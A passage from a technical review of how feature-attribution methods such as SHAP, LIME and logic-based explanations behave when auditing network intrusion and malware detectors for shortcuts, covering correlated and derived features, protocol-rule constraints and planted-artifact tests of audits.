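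The interaction scores don't show that header and import features are dependent, although they probably are. Two features can be informative together without being correlated. For example, if attacks and benign traffic come from the same two machines and use the same two ports, but on each machine the attacks use one port and the benign traffic uses the other, with the ports swapped between machines, then port and machine together determine the label. If all four combinations of port and machine are equally common, the two features are independent, and replacing either one with a randomly drawn value never creates an impossible record.

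The dependence measurements show that the lemmas' conditions are realistic, at least in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, but not how large the resulting errors are. Measuring those errors would require comparing interventional and conditional scores for the same detector and files.

### The duplicate-feature test

Mohseni and colleagues designed their main experiment to confirm the dilution lemma, which predicts that adding one copy of a feature reduces the original's score by 50%. They added an exact copy of each of 20 features in EMBER-2018 and compared the SHAP scores with and without the copies. For LightGBM, the original features' total fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.061, while the copies received 2.262.

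The match is impressive only if the detector stayed the same. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but their account of the results implies that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. A detector can split only on features that were present when it was trained, yet they say that LightGBM splits on only some of the copies, and they attribute XGBoost's erratic results to how it breaks ties between duplicates.

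The credit that the copies received also suggests that the trees used them. Mohseni and colleagues don't name their estimator, but if it was Tree SHAP, the trees must have used the copies, because both versions of Tree SHAP give zero credit to a feature that no tree uses. A truly conditional estimator could have credited unused copies, but it would be an unusual choice for over 2,000 features, and they would probably have described how they estimated the conditional distributions.

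If the detectors were retrained with the copies, the test is much weaker evidence for the lemma. A retrained ensemble may use the original column in some trees and the copy in others. SHAP should then divide the credit between them, because the new detector depends on both.

The results with more copies also don't fit the lemma, which predicts that with 100 copies of a feature, the original loses 99% of its credit. In LightGBM, the loss settled between 40% and 50%. Mohseni and colleagues explain that the trees ignore most of the extra copies. This is plausible, but conditional SHAP would credit those copies even if the trees ignored them. In XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit and others gained credit, with an average loss of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. The lemma makes the same prediction for every type of model, so it can't explain why LightGBM and XGBoost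 differ.

A cleaner test would keep the original detector and add a wrapper that accepts the copies but discards them before prediction. Interventional SHAP should then leave every original score unchanged, while conditional SHAP should move credit to the copies.

The experiment is still useful to auditors, because the detectors they examine have usually been trained without removing duplicate columns. It suggests that when the training data contain a second copy of a shortcut, each copy can get about half the score that a single column would. Switching to interventional SHAP doesn't prevent this when the detector uses both copies.

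### Rankings that change with the random seed

Retraining can also change which of two correlated features ranks higher. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are interchangeable, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. Two equally good models can rely on different features in the pair, so no single ranking of the two is right for both models.

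For gradient boosting, they derive that whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to choose gets up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 5.3 times. This could explain XGBoost's erratic results in the duplicate-feature test. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

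One remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average their SHAP scores. Interchangeable features then tie, and fewer than 1% of rankings flip. The average can support a claim about detectors trained on a certain dataset, but it doesn't describe any particular detector. Someone auditing one deployed detector needs that detector's own scores, in which a low rank for one of two correlated columns is not evidence that the information they share is unimportant.

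### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version of SHAP is right in general. Interventional scores describe how a particular model uses its inputs, whereas conditional scores also reflect relationships in the data.

They illustrate the first case with a model that predicts loan defaults. When they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly that feature's interventional score. The example shows what the score means, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is better.

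The second case was a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The first model tested was a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also gave credit to genes the model had ignored. Interventional scores gave similarly good results with a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

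Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional SHAP on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so an input's effect is how the output changes when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. Conditional SHAP mixes the other inputs' effects into the score, because observing one input's value also changes what we expect the others to be. The argument is only about how the model's inputs affect its output, so it doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

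This argument is right for an auditor who wants to know whether a detector uses a column, but it doesn't make the detector's behaviour on impossible records informative. It also can't be used to predict what happens when an attacker changes computers, which changes the address, the time-to-live and the port range all at once.

Conditional scores can help auditors find traces of a column that engineers removed. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave the index credit because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs. An auditor could check for a deleted source address in the same way. However, if all the attacks came from one machine, its address could score highly either because the detector recognises the machine by other traces or because it correctly detects the attacks. To tell these apart, the auditor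 needs records where the machine and the attack don't occur together, such as benign traffic from that machine or the same attack from another one.

For questions about the dataset, retraining is usually simpler than conditional SHAP. Frye and colleagues compared the two methods on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and averaged how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP scores of a single model trained on all ten. Neither method can be calculated exactly with 81 flow features, but an auditor can still retrain without a few suspect groups of features.

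Logic-based attribution doesn't require choosing stand-ins. For each alert, it finds a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the same output whatever the other features are, so the explanation never includes a copy of a feature if the detector ignores that copy. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compared a tool of this kind with Tree SHAP on 268 alerts from detectors for mobile networks. The logic-based explanations were shorter and more consistent, and they included all of SHAP's top-ranked features. But the guarantee must also hold for records that could never occur. If a detector needs both an IP and a MAC address to raise an alarm, the explanation must list both, even if one always implies the other in real traffic.

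### Restricting SHAP to realistic inputs

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws missing features as interventional SHAP does, but averages the detector's output only over combinations of feature values that look realistic. To identify these combinations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell real records from artificially mixed ones, or set a minimum for how common similar records must be.

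They tested it on a model that used only the first of two correlated features (correlation 0.85). They then changed the model so that the second feature mattered on unrealistic inputs. The table gives the share of records for which each method wrongly ranked the second feature first.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

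Conditional SHAP made this mistake for over 30% of records even with the original model. ManifoldShap is therefore slightly less accurate on a well-behaved model but much better protected against odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs. A stricter definition of "realistic" increases both the protection and the errors.

They also tested whether ManifoldShap could expose a hidden bias. They built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone on realistic records, and from unrelated columns on everything else. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an unrelated column first. This is close to a best case, because the model and ManifoldShap used the same classifier to decide which records were realistic. An auditor wouldn't know how a dishonest vendor's model separated realistic records from the rest.

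The restriction doesn't prevent dilution by exact copies. If B and C are always equal, all realistic records with a given value of C have the same value of B. ManifoldShap then gives the same answer as conditional SHAP, 0.2 each, even if the detector ignores C. It helps most when features are related but can still vary separately.

### Scoring and removing groups

When several columns carry the same information, the auditor can treat them as one feature. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups, so that all the columns in a group become known or missing together. In the first example, B and its copy get 0.4 as a group with either version of SHAP. If the IP and MAC addresses form a group, the software takes both from the same background record, so they always match. The addresses then get the full 0.4 and the unrelated feature U gets nothing.

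Grouping also makes exact calculation possible, since ten groups have only 1,024 subsets.

Adding up the individual scores is simpler than scoring features as a group, but it can give a different answer. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if the IP address, the MAC address and a high packet count are all present, and 0 otherwise. If all three are absent from the reference input, each feature scores one-third, so the two addresses add up to two-thirds. Scored as a group, the addresses get one-half, and so does the packet count. If the detector also required a third address, the summed score for the addresses would rise to three-quarters. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when the groups are independent and their effects are additive. In their simulations, the gap grew with the correlation between groups in linear models, and it was large in a model with non-linear interactions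 between groups.

Choosing the groups is the difficult part. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence, and trying more than one grouping. For an audit, it is best to group features that share a cause identified in the collection record, such as all those that depend on the attacker's operating system. Clustering can find relationships missing from the record. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) clusters features using the maximal information coefficient, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

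A group score doesn't show which of its columns matters, and a group that mixes artifacts with legitimate signals is hard to interpret. Correlated groups cause the same problems as correlated features, though usually to a lesser degree. The auditor can check the individual scores within any high-ranking group.

Many engineers instead delete one feature from each highly correlated pair before training. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* does this for correlations above 0.95. Deleting features reduces dilution but leaves the artifact in the data, possibly under a less suspicious name. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the 5G-NIDD dataset as having one column for the time-to-live and another for a hop count, calculated as 255 minus the time-to-live. If engineers keep only the hop count, an auditor may think it measures just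 distance and miss that it also reveals the sender's operating system. The audit should therefore list the deleted columns beside the ones that replaced them.

The auditor should also ablate each of these groups as a whole, because retraining without just one of several duplicate columns doesn't reduce performance. To mask a group, the auditor can replace all its columns with the values from one other record, which keeps the values within the group consistent.

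## When features are engineered or bound by protocol rules

Some features are correlated because software computes them from the same raw data. In a flow record, for example, the mean packet length is the byte count divided by the packet count. An auditor can read the formula in the feature-extraction code instead of estimating the relationship. But these relationships can still mislead an audit that removes or scores features.

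### Features that outlast their source

Deleting a suspect column leaves in place any features computed from it. D'hooge and colleagues found published detectors whose developers had tried to remove the metadata but had added new features based on it. A detector by Atli, Miche and Jung (2018), tested on ISCX-IDS2012, and MalAlert (2019), tested on CTU-13, both used statistics computed over connections grouped by IP address.

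Such statistics can identify a machine as well as its address does. Suppose the attacker's machine makes 12,000 connections in a recording, and no other machine makes exactly that many. A column that counts connections per source address then has the value 12,000 in all of the attacker's records and in no others. Replacing each address with a random code before counting would not change the counts, because each machine's connections would still be grouped together.

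A feature counted over a short period is less likely to identify a machine than a total for the whole recording. *Shallow and Deep Networks Intrusion Detection System* (2017) describes features computed over two seconds, or over 100 connections, for the same host or service. A two-second count depends mostly on what the machine is doing at the time.

NSL-KDD has no destination port, but it does have the service name, which is a more direct substitute. The makers of UNSW-NB15 removed the port from their prepared training and test sets but kept the service. D'hooge and colleagues list six detectors that used the service on NSL-KDD and five that used it on UNSW-NB15. The service can be less predictive than the port. On UNSW-NB15's prepared sets, the service alone gave only 56.7% accuracy.

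Checksums are an easily overlooked source of shortcuts because they are calculated from other fields. Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, examined ten studies that detect attacks from single packets. The developers of one detector had removed the IP addresses but kept the internet checksum, which helps the receiver notice transmission errors. Kostas and colleagues suspect that the checksum leaked the addresses, since its calculation includes both of them. The checksum alone is a noisy clue because it also depends on fields that vary between packets, such as the length. A model that has those fields too could in principle subtract them and recover the sum of the addresses, but Kostas and colleagues didn't test whether this detector did so.

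Some derived features don't inherit the artifact. A connection's duration, for example, is its end time minus its start time, which removes the date. But a model can recover a deleted feature from two derived ones. The Windows features in *EMBER2024* include the date of a file's most recent certificate and the difference between that date and the time the file was compiled. If engineers drop the compilation time because the malware is older than the benign files, a model can still calculate it from those two features for any signed file.

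### Hashed and binned features

Windows programs import too many different functions for each to have its own column, so Anderson and Roth (2018) used the hashing trick in *EMBER*. A fixed formula assigns each name to one of a limited number of columns, called bins. *EMBER* uses 1,024 bins for imported functions, 256 for the libraries that contain them, and only ten for each list of header properties.

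The hashing trick can put several names in the same bin, as *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick* (2015) explains. If the files in a collection import 50,000 different functions, each bin covers about 49 of them on average. A high SHAP score for one bin then doesn't identify the function responsible. The usual version of the trick also gives each name a plus or minus sign, so two names in one bin can cancel out and leave a zero, as if the file had neither.

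Tracing a bin is easier within a single file, where an auditor can usually hash the imports to find the function that filled it. Anderson and Roth's example program imports 41 functions, and a given function has less than a 4% chance of sharing its bin with another. But the detector learned how to treat that bin from all the training files, where other functions may have filled it. A harmless function can therefore get a high score because malware often imports a different function that hashes to the same bin. Collisions are more likely in the ten-bin header features, where five properties have a 70% chance of at least one shared bin.

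Anderson and Roth published the readable names along with the code that hashes them. An auditor can hash every name in the training data, list those that fall into the suspect bin, and count how often each occurs in malware and in benign files. Retraining with a separate column for each listed name would then show which names the new model uses.

EMBER's string features are harder to trace because they only summarize a file's strings, for example by counting web addresses. *EMBER2024* instead searches for 76 specific strings or patterns, so a high attribution score can be traced to one of them. It still hashes the Rich header, which records the tools that built the program and could reveal a compiler artifact.

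Grouping a number into ranges can substantially change SHAP scores even when the classifier stays the same, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) repeated the test with ages in census data. Grouping ages changed the predicted class for only 0.8–5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP scores for a large majority. Neither result comes from security data, but engineers often group ports and packet sizes in the same way. Auditors should be wary of comparing scores between detectors that use different groupings.

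### Rules that a real connection obeys

SHAP and LIME create altered records, some of which are impossible because they break protocol rules or arithmetic. The table shows a UDP record to be explained and a TCP record that SHAP might use as background. TCP opens a connection with packets that carry a SYN flag, but UDP has no such flags.

| Column | Explained record | Background record |
|---|---|---|
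| Protocol | UDP | TCP |
| SYN flags | 0 | 2 |
| Packets | 4 | 10 |
| Total bytes | 400 | 6,000 |
| Shortest packet (bytes) | 60 | 40 |
| Mean packet (bytes) | 100 | 600 |
| Longest packet (bytes) | 140 | 1,500 |
| Length range (bytes) | 80 | 1,460 |
| Duration (seconds) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Packets per second | 20 | 5 |

Network traffic records must obey the rules of their protocols. *STAN* (2020) checks artificially generated traffic to ensure that non-TCP records have no TCP flags and that packets are at least 40 bytes long for TCP and 28 for UDP. Other rules are arithmetic: the mean packet length lies between the shortest and longest lengths, the range is the difference between those two, and total bytes equal the number of packets times the mean length.

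Taking one column at a time from the background record, as SHAP can, gives results like these:

- *Mean length:* the mean becomes 600 bytes, but the longest packet has only 140.
- *SYN flags:* a UDP connection now has two TCP flags.
- *Packets:* ten packets of at least 60 bytes each supposedly add up to 400 bytes.
- *Longest packet:* one packet of 1,500 bytes is larger than the whole connection.

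Only the protocol can change alone, because a TCP record has no SYN flags if the recording began after the connection opened. The ten columns of these two records can combine in 1,024 ways, but only six obey the rules. The eight columns other than protocol and SYN flags must all come from the same record, or the arithmetic fails. For either choice of record, three of the four combinations of protocol and SYN flags are possible.

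LIME can break the rules that traffic features must follow, because it adds random noise to each number. It might produce a mean packet length of 118 bytes when the longest packet is 109 bytes, or a SYN count of −0.4. Integrated gradients breaks fewer of these rules. Halfway along a straight path between a UDP record and a TCP record, the range of packet lengths still equals the longest length minus the shortest. But in one example, the midpoint has 7 packets with a mean length of 350 bytes, which makes 2,450 bytes, while the total is 3,200 bytes. Its protocol is also half UDP and half TCP.

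Malware features are also constrained. EMBER converts a file's byte counts into 256 shares that add up to one, so changing only one share produces a combination that no file could have.

Auditors have to choose carefully which rules to enforce. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) separates protocol rules from deployment rules, which hold only on a particular network, such as a rule that web traffic originates only inside the network. Software that learns rules from a dataset might also learn that every connection above a certain rate comes from the attacker's address. Enforcing that rule would prevent the auditor from changing the address and the rate separately to test which one the detector uses. Rules can also go out of date. *STAN* requires normal web traffic on port 443 to use TCP, but some of it now uses QUIC, which runs over UDP.

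### The protocol-aware audit

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, tested how explanations change when the explanation methods account for such rules. They define a rule-valid set as all records that obey a declared list of rules. The list covers allowed values, orderings such as the mean not exceeding the maximum, protocol conditions such as no TCP flags on non-TCP records, and formulas for derived columns.

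They then prove a theorem about two detectors that respond identically to rule-valid records but may differ on others. If an explanation method queries only rule-valid records, it gives the same explanation for both detectors, as long as its random choices are the same. The first query is identical, so both detectors return the same answer, which leads to the same second query, and so on. For methods that use gradients, the detectors' gradients must match too. If the method also queries impossible records, the two explanations can differ even though the detectors respond identically to every real connection.

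Queries that obey the rules would therefore stop a vendor from hiding a detector behind a harmless model, unless the vendor's software also recognises valid but unusual queries. The theorem doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the queries of four methods. One of these methods, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a reference input.

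| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random noise around the record | Categories sampled from training records with one protocol, noise on the other columns, then repair |
| Kernel SHAP | Missing values from background records | Missing values from benign records, then repair |
| Other SHAP estimators | Background records | Benign background records, no repair |
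| Integrated gradients | Straight path from an all-zero reference | Path from a training record near the decision threshold, with categories switched in one step |
| DeepLIFT | All-zero reference | Training record near the decision threshold |

The repair step restores the ordering of statistics, sets TCP flags to zero for non-TCP traffic, and recomputes derived columns. Only LIME and Kernel SHAP use it, so points along the integrated gradients path can still break these rules.

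Repair also changes what a score means. In the example above, Kernel SHAP would recompute the length range from the longest and shortest packet lengths in every query, regardless of its original value. The range would therefore score zero even if the detector used no other column, and its attribution would go to the two lengths. An auditor should score a derived column and its sources as a group.

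#### Effects on LIME

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost on each of four datasets. To measure repeatability, they generated each explanation several times and divided the number of top features that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either. The table shows the change from standard to protocol-aware LIME.

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
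|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

The six cases with perfect repeatability fell to an average of 0.575, which corresponds to about seven shared features in two lists of ten. El-Mahmoud and colleagues reasonably conclude that repeatability depends on how LIME creates its altered copies. But the perfect scores are odd, because a random method should not be perfectly repeatable for every model on two datasets and so unstable on the other two. On those, standard LIME averaged only 0.31 and the protocol-aware version 0.58. Reusing one random seed would produce perfect scores, and so would copies that all get the same output, if the software always breaks ties in the same way. The paper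 doesn't report its seeds, so the drop isn't good evidence that impossible records had made standard LIME look reliable.

They also measured faithfulness by replacing highly ranked features with their averages and checking whether larger attributions correlated with larger drops in the detector's score. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. The network's correlation fell from 0.49 to −0.30 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and rose from −0.05 to 0.20 on NSL-KDD.

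This test can't show which version of LIME is better, because replacing features with averages can itself create impossible records. A protocol-aware explanation could accurately describe how the detector behaves on real connections and still score poorly on it.

Another result also casts doubt on protocol-aware LIME. El-Mahmoud and colleagues had a list of six to eight relevant features for each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The method's top 15 features included, on average, only 6.4% of the listed features. If the data had about 80 columns, 15 chosen at random would include about 19% of them. The score may be low because the detector relied on other features, possibly shortcuts, but the best method for each of seven attacks found between 40% and 63% of the listed features. Protocol-aware LIME also took 14 to 18 times as long as standard LIME.

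#### What the experiments leave open

El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed LIME's sampling and added repair at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. They also didn't measure how often the standard queries broke the rules, and they didn't publish the exact rules for each dataset.

Records that follow the rules may still be unrealistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish them from records that resemble the data and from records that some real packet sequence could produce, but they enforced only the rules. In the earlier example, changing UDP to TCP without adding SYN flags breaks no rule, although such a record might be rare. The researchers also did not test whether the new queries make a known artifact easier to find.

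### Tracing features back to raw data

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by recording each column's raw data source, formula, and any grouping or time window. The extraction code is the best place to find these details, since column names can mislead. The table shows why the formula matters.

| Column | Raw source | Can it still reveal the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per address in the whole recording | Source address | Yes, if the totals differ between machines |
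| Service name | Destination port | Mostly |
| Manufacturer code | Hardware (MAC) address | Partly |
| Duration | Start and end times | Not the date |
| Certificate date minus compilation time | Both dates | Yes, if the certificate date is also a column |

The auditor should then retrain without every column that can reveal a suspect source. A column with two sources belongs in both groups. Roy and Minu included manufacturer codes among their host identifiers, but put the client fingerprint, which may identify a machine's software, with the application fields. Their test without host identifiers therefore kept a column that could have helped the detector recognise the attacker's machine.

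Removing a whole group of features can also remove real evidence, such as the number of ports a scanner contacts. To separate shortcuts from that evidence, the auditor can change the raw data and recompute the features, for example by reassigning some benign connections to the attacker's address. If the detector starts flagging those connections when only their per-address totals have changed, it is using the totals to recognise the machine.

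An auditor can also apply attribution to raw data, by scoring five properties of the recorded packets (addresses, ports, timing, sizes, and protocol with its flags) instead of 80 columns. For each of the 32 combinations of these properties, the auditor edits the packets, runs the extraction code and queries the detector. Derived columns then stay consistent, including any the auditor missed. The auditor needs the original packet recordings and, if any features count other connections, must rerun extraction on the whole recording. The edits must also produce valid packets, so changing a packet's size means changing its contents to match.

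For Windows programs, the corresponding parts are the imports, the certificate, the Rich header and the empty space between sections. EMBER doesn't include the original files, but it identifies each one by a unique code, and *EMBER2024* provides software that lets users with an access key download its files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Without the files, an auditor can edit EMBER's readable features and convert them to bins again. This is quicker, but deleting an import from the list doesn't update the byte frequencies, which would change if the import were removed from the program itself.

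## Testing whether an audit would catch a shortcut

If an audit finds no shortcut, either the detector has none or the audit missed one. An auditor can estimate how often audits miss shortcuts by planting artifacts in the training data and checking whether the usual procedure finds them.

### Planting an artifact

A planted-shortcut test has six steps:

1. Add an artifact to one class in the training data. For network traffic, this could mean giving most attack packets an unusual time-to-live and recomputing the features.
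2. Retrain the detector on the edited data, and train a second one on the original data for comparison.
3. Confirm that the first detector uses the artifact. Add it to benign test records, remove it from attacks, and measure how the scores change.
4. Run the whole audit on both detectors and note where the artifact ranks.
5. Give the results to someone who doesn't know what the artifact is or which detector learned from it, and ask for a list of suspected artifacts.
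6. Repeat with weaker artifacts and with artifacts spread over more columns.

Without step 3, the auditor can't interpret a low rank, because a low rank is correct if the detector ignores the artifact. The auditor should measure changes in the score as well as in the verdict. Suppose attacks and benign records are equally common, and the other features make a record 95% likely to be an attack. A planted column that agrees with the label 90% of the time, independently of the other features, would raise this to 99.4% if it indicates an attack and lower it to 67.9% if it indicates a benign record. The verdict is the same in both cases, even though the detector uses the column.

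*Table2Image* (2024) gives a simple way to vary the artifact's strength in tabular data. It adds a column that agrees with the label in a chosen share of training records, such as 60%, and is random in the test data. An agreement of 60% is only slightly better than chance with two classes but is a strong clue with ten. Attribution scores should fall as the artifact gets weaker. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports this pattern for the SHAP scores of words planted in Yelp reviews.

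Spreading the artifact across more columns shows how many are needed to hide it. Suppose its total attribution is 0.4 and the tenth-highest score among the other features is 0.07. If the detector relies equally on five artifact columns, each scores 0.08 and at least one reaches the top ten, but with six, each scores 0.067 and none does.

The auditor should fix the cut-off, such as the top ten, before seeing results. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), on text classifiers, points out that a score can separate cases with a shortcut from those without one almost perfectly, even when the gap between their scores is tiny. Detection accuracy then depends on choosing exactly the right threshold.

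An audit that finds all 20 planted artifacts could still have a true miss rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and that bound applies only to artifacts similar to the planted ones. The test evaluates the audit, not the original detector. A detector trained with a strong planted artifact may rely less on the real artifacts.

### Triggers in image classifiers

Most of the evidence on planted signals comes from images. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted triggers in 36 classifiers. A trigger is a small patch that makes a classifier output a label chosen in advance. They tested seven explanation methods, and only one uncovered the whole trigger. To check whether a highlighted region mattered, they restored its original pixels and measured how often the classifier returned to the correct label.

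The results depended on the trigger's size and position. In one network, restoring the region that LIME highlighted corrected 98% of images when the trigger was a 20-pixel square in the corner, but only 60% when it was a 60-pixel square. Moving the larger trigger from the corner to random positions raised the rate for Guided Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, from 37% to 91%. The same change lowered the rate for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, from 45% to 9%. Finding one planted artifact is therefore not enough reason to choose a method.

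Triggers are also easier to find than most artifacts because a trigger overrides everything else in the image. An artifact usually points to the same label as the real evidence, so a model can use both. Researchers still use triggers to compare attribution methods, as in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024).

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

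Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

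To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They treated a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal. They then measured how similar the models' heatmaps were, with 1 meaning identical. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

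| Heatmaps compared | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Relying model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Relying and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high value in the first row means the method finds a tag the user knows to look for. In the second row, a high value means someone who sees only untagged images gets no warning. In the third, it means the method highlights the tag even though the model doesn't rely on it. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients, was best at finding the known tag but most prone to false alarms. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur.

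Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a visible signal the user already suspects but can't reveal an unknown one. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. By their own guide, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the integrated gradients heatmaps of the two models differed considerably. Retraining alone also changes heatmaps, so the natural comparison would be with the similarity between two normal models. Some of the attributions counted as false alarms may be correct, since a model can respond to the tag without changing its verdict.

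They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They told some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation shown | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
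| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Response to named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the signals and saw a test of the model's response to named concepts rejected the faulty models. People who saw heatmaps but didn't know about the signals gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a 4, whereas people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the heatmaps made people less sure about the faulty models, but not enough to reject them.

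#### A reply from a trained classifier

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) criticises the similarity measure. In a toy example, ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 for finding a known stripe, but pure noise scored 0.965. The researchers instead trained 100 models with each artifact and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a model trained with the artifact.

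On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of heatmaps when the artifact was a square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise. Guessing would give 50%. The heatmaps therefore contain information about shortcuts, though Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see it. However, the classifier learned from other models with the same artifact, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find an unfamiliar kind of artifact.

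#### From images to security data

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply outside images. Auditors of security data have two advantages. Table columns have names, so an auditor can ask where each of 80 columns comes from without having to notice a visual pattern. An auditor with the training data can also explain records that contain the artifact, unlike someone who sees only untagged X-rays.

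An outsider who tests a finished detector on other traffic has a harder task, because if none of that traffic comes from the original attacker's machine, the explanations may never point to that machine's address. Byte-level detectors are probably the most similar to image classifiers. A missing Ethernet header moves every later field, so, as with the blur, an auditor can't see it in any single input.

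There seems to be no comparable experiment with security analysts. In the literature that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed, researchers evaluated explanations with user studies in only 14% of cases. *PROVEX* (2025), which describes an explainer for intrusion alerts, gives a reason to test analysts as well as software. A detector flagged some rare but harmless maintenance events, and the explainer accurately showed that it had flagged them because they were unusual. *PROVEX* warns that such an explanation might make a false alarm seem justified, although it could also help an analyst notice the mistake.

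In a related test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered records to fool intrusion detectors and checked how highly LIME ranked the altered features. LIME found these features at a rate of 6.4% with its top feature and 20.0% with its top three. The protocol-aware version of LIME found them at rates of 15.2% and 38.4%. These figures don't measure how often an audit would miss a shortcut, because altering a feature doesn't establish that the detector relies on it.

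### Five explainers for Android malware

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of explainers in malware detection, now mostly of historical interest. It applied LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two rule-producing methods, Anchor and LORE, to random forests. The explainers' top features for the same app and forest overlapped by less than 0.3 on average, where 1 means identical lists. For one app, the permission to read text messages was evidence of malware according to LIME and evidence against it according to SHAP.

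They proposed three measures:

- *Stability* is the overlap between explanations from nearly identical forests, with 98 to 101 trees. It was about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP, below 0.6 for Anchor and LORE, and below 0.4 for LEMNA.
- *Robustness* is how much more an app's explanation resembles those of its own malware family than those of other families. On one dataset, LIME scored 0.61, SHAP 0.35, Anchor 0.27, LORE 0.15 and LEMNA 0.14.
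- *Effectiveness* is the share of apps whose predicted label changes when the top features are flipped from present to absent or the reverse. LIME did best and LEMNA worst.

Warnecke and colleagues found LIME and Kernel SHAP much less stable. Fan and colleagues tested detectors with only 295 features, which probably made the explanations less noisy.

None of the three measures tests whether an explainer would expose an artifact. The malware came from published collections and all the benign apps came from Google Play, so the forests may have learned to recognise an app's market or age. An explainer that consistently picked out features that reflect market or age but look legitimate could still score well on all three measures. Flipping features can also create apps that couldn't exist.

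### SHAP and logic-based attribution in 5G

The table shows how many features Tree SHAP and the logic-based method listed per alert in Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's comparison.

| Dataset | Features in the data | SHAP | Logic-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

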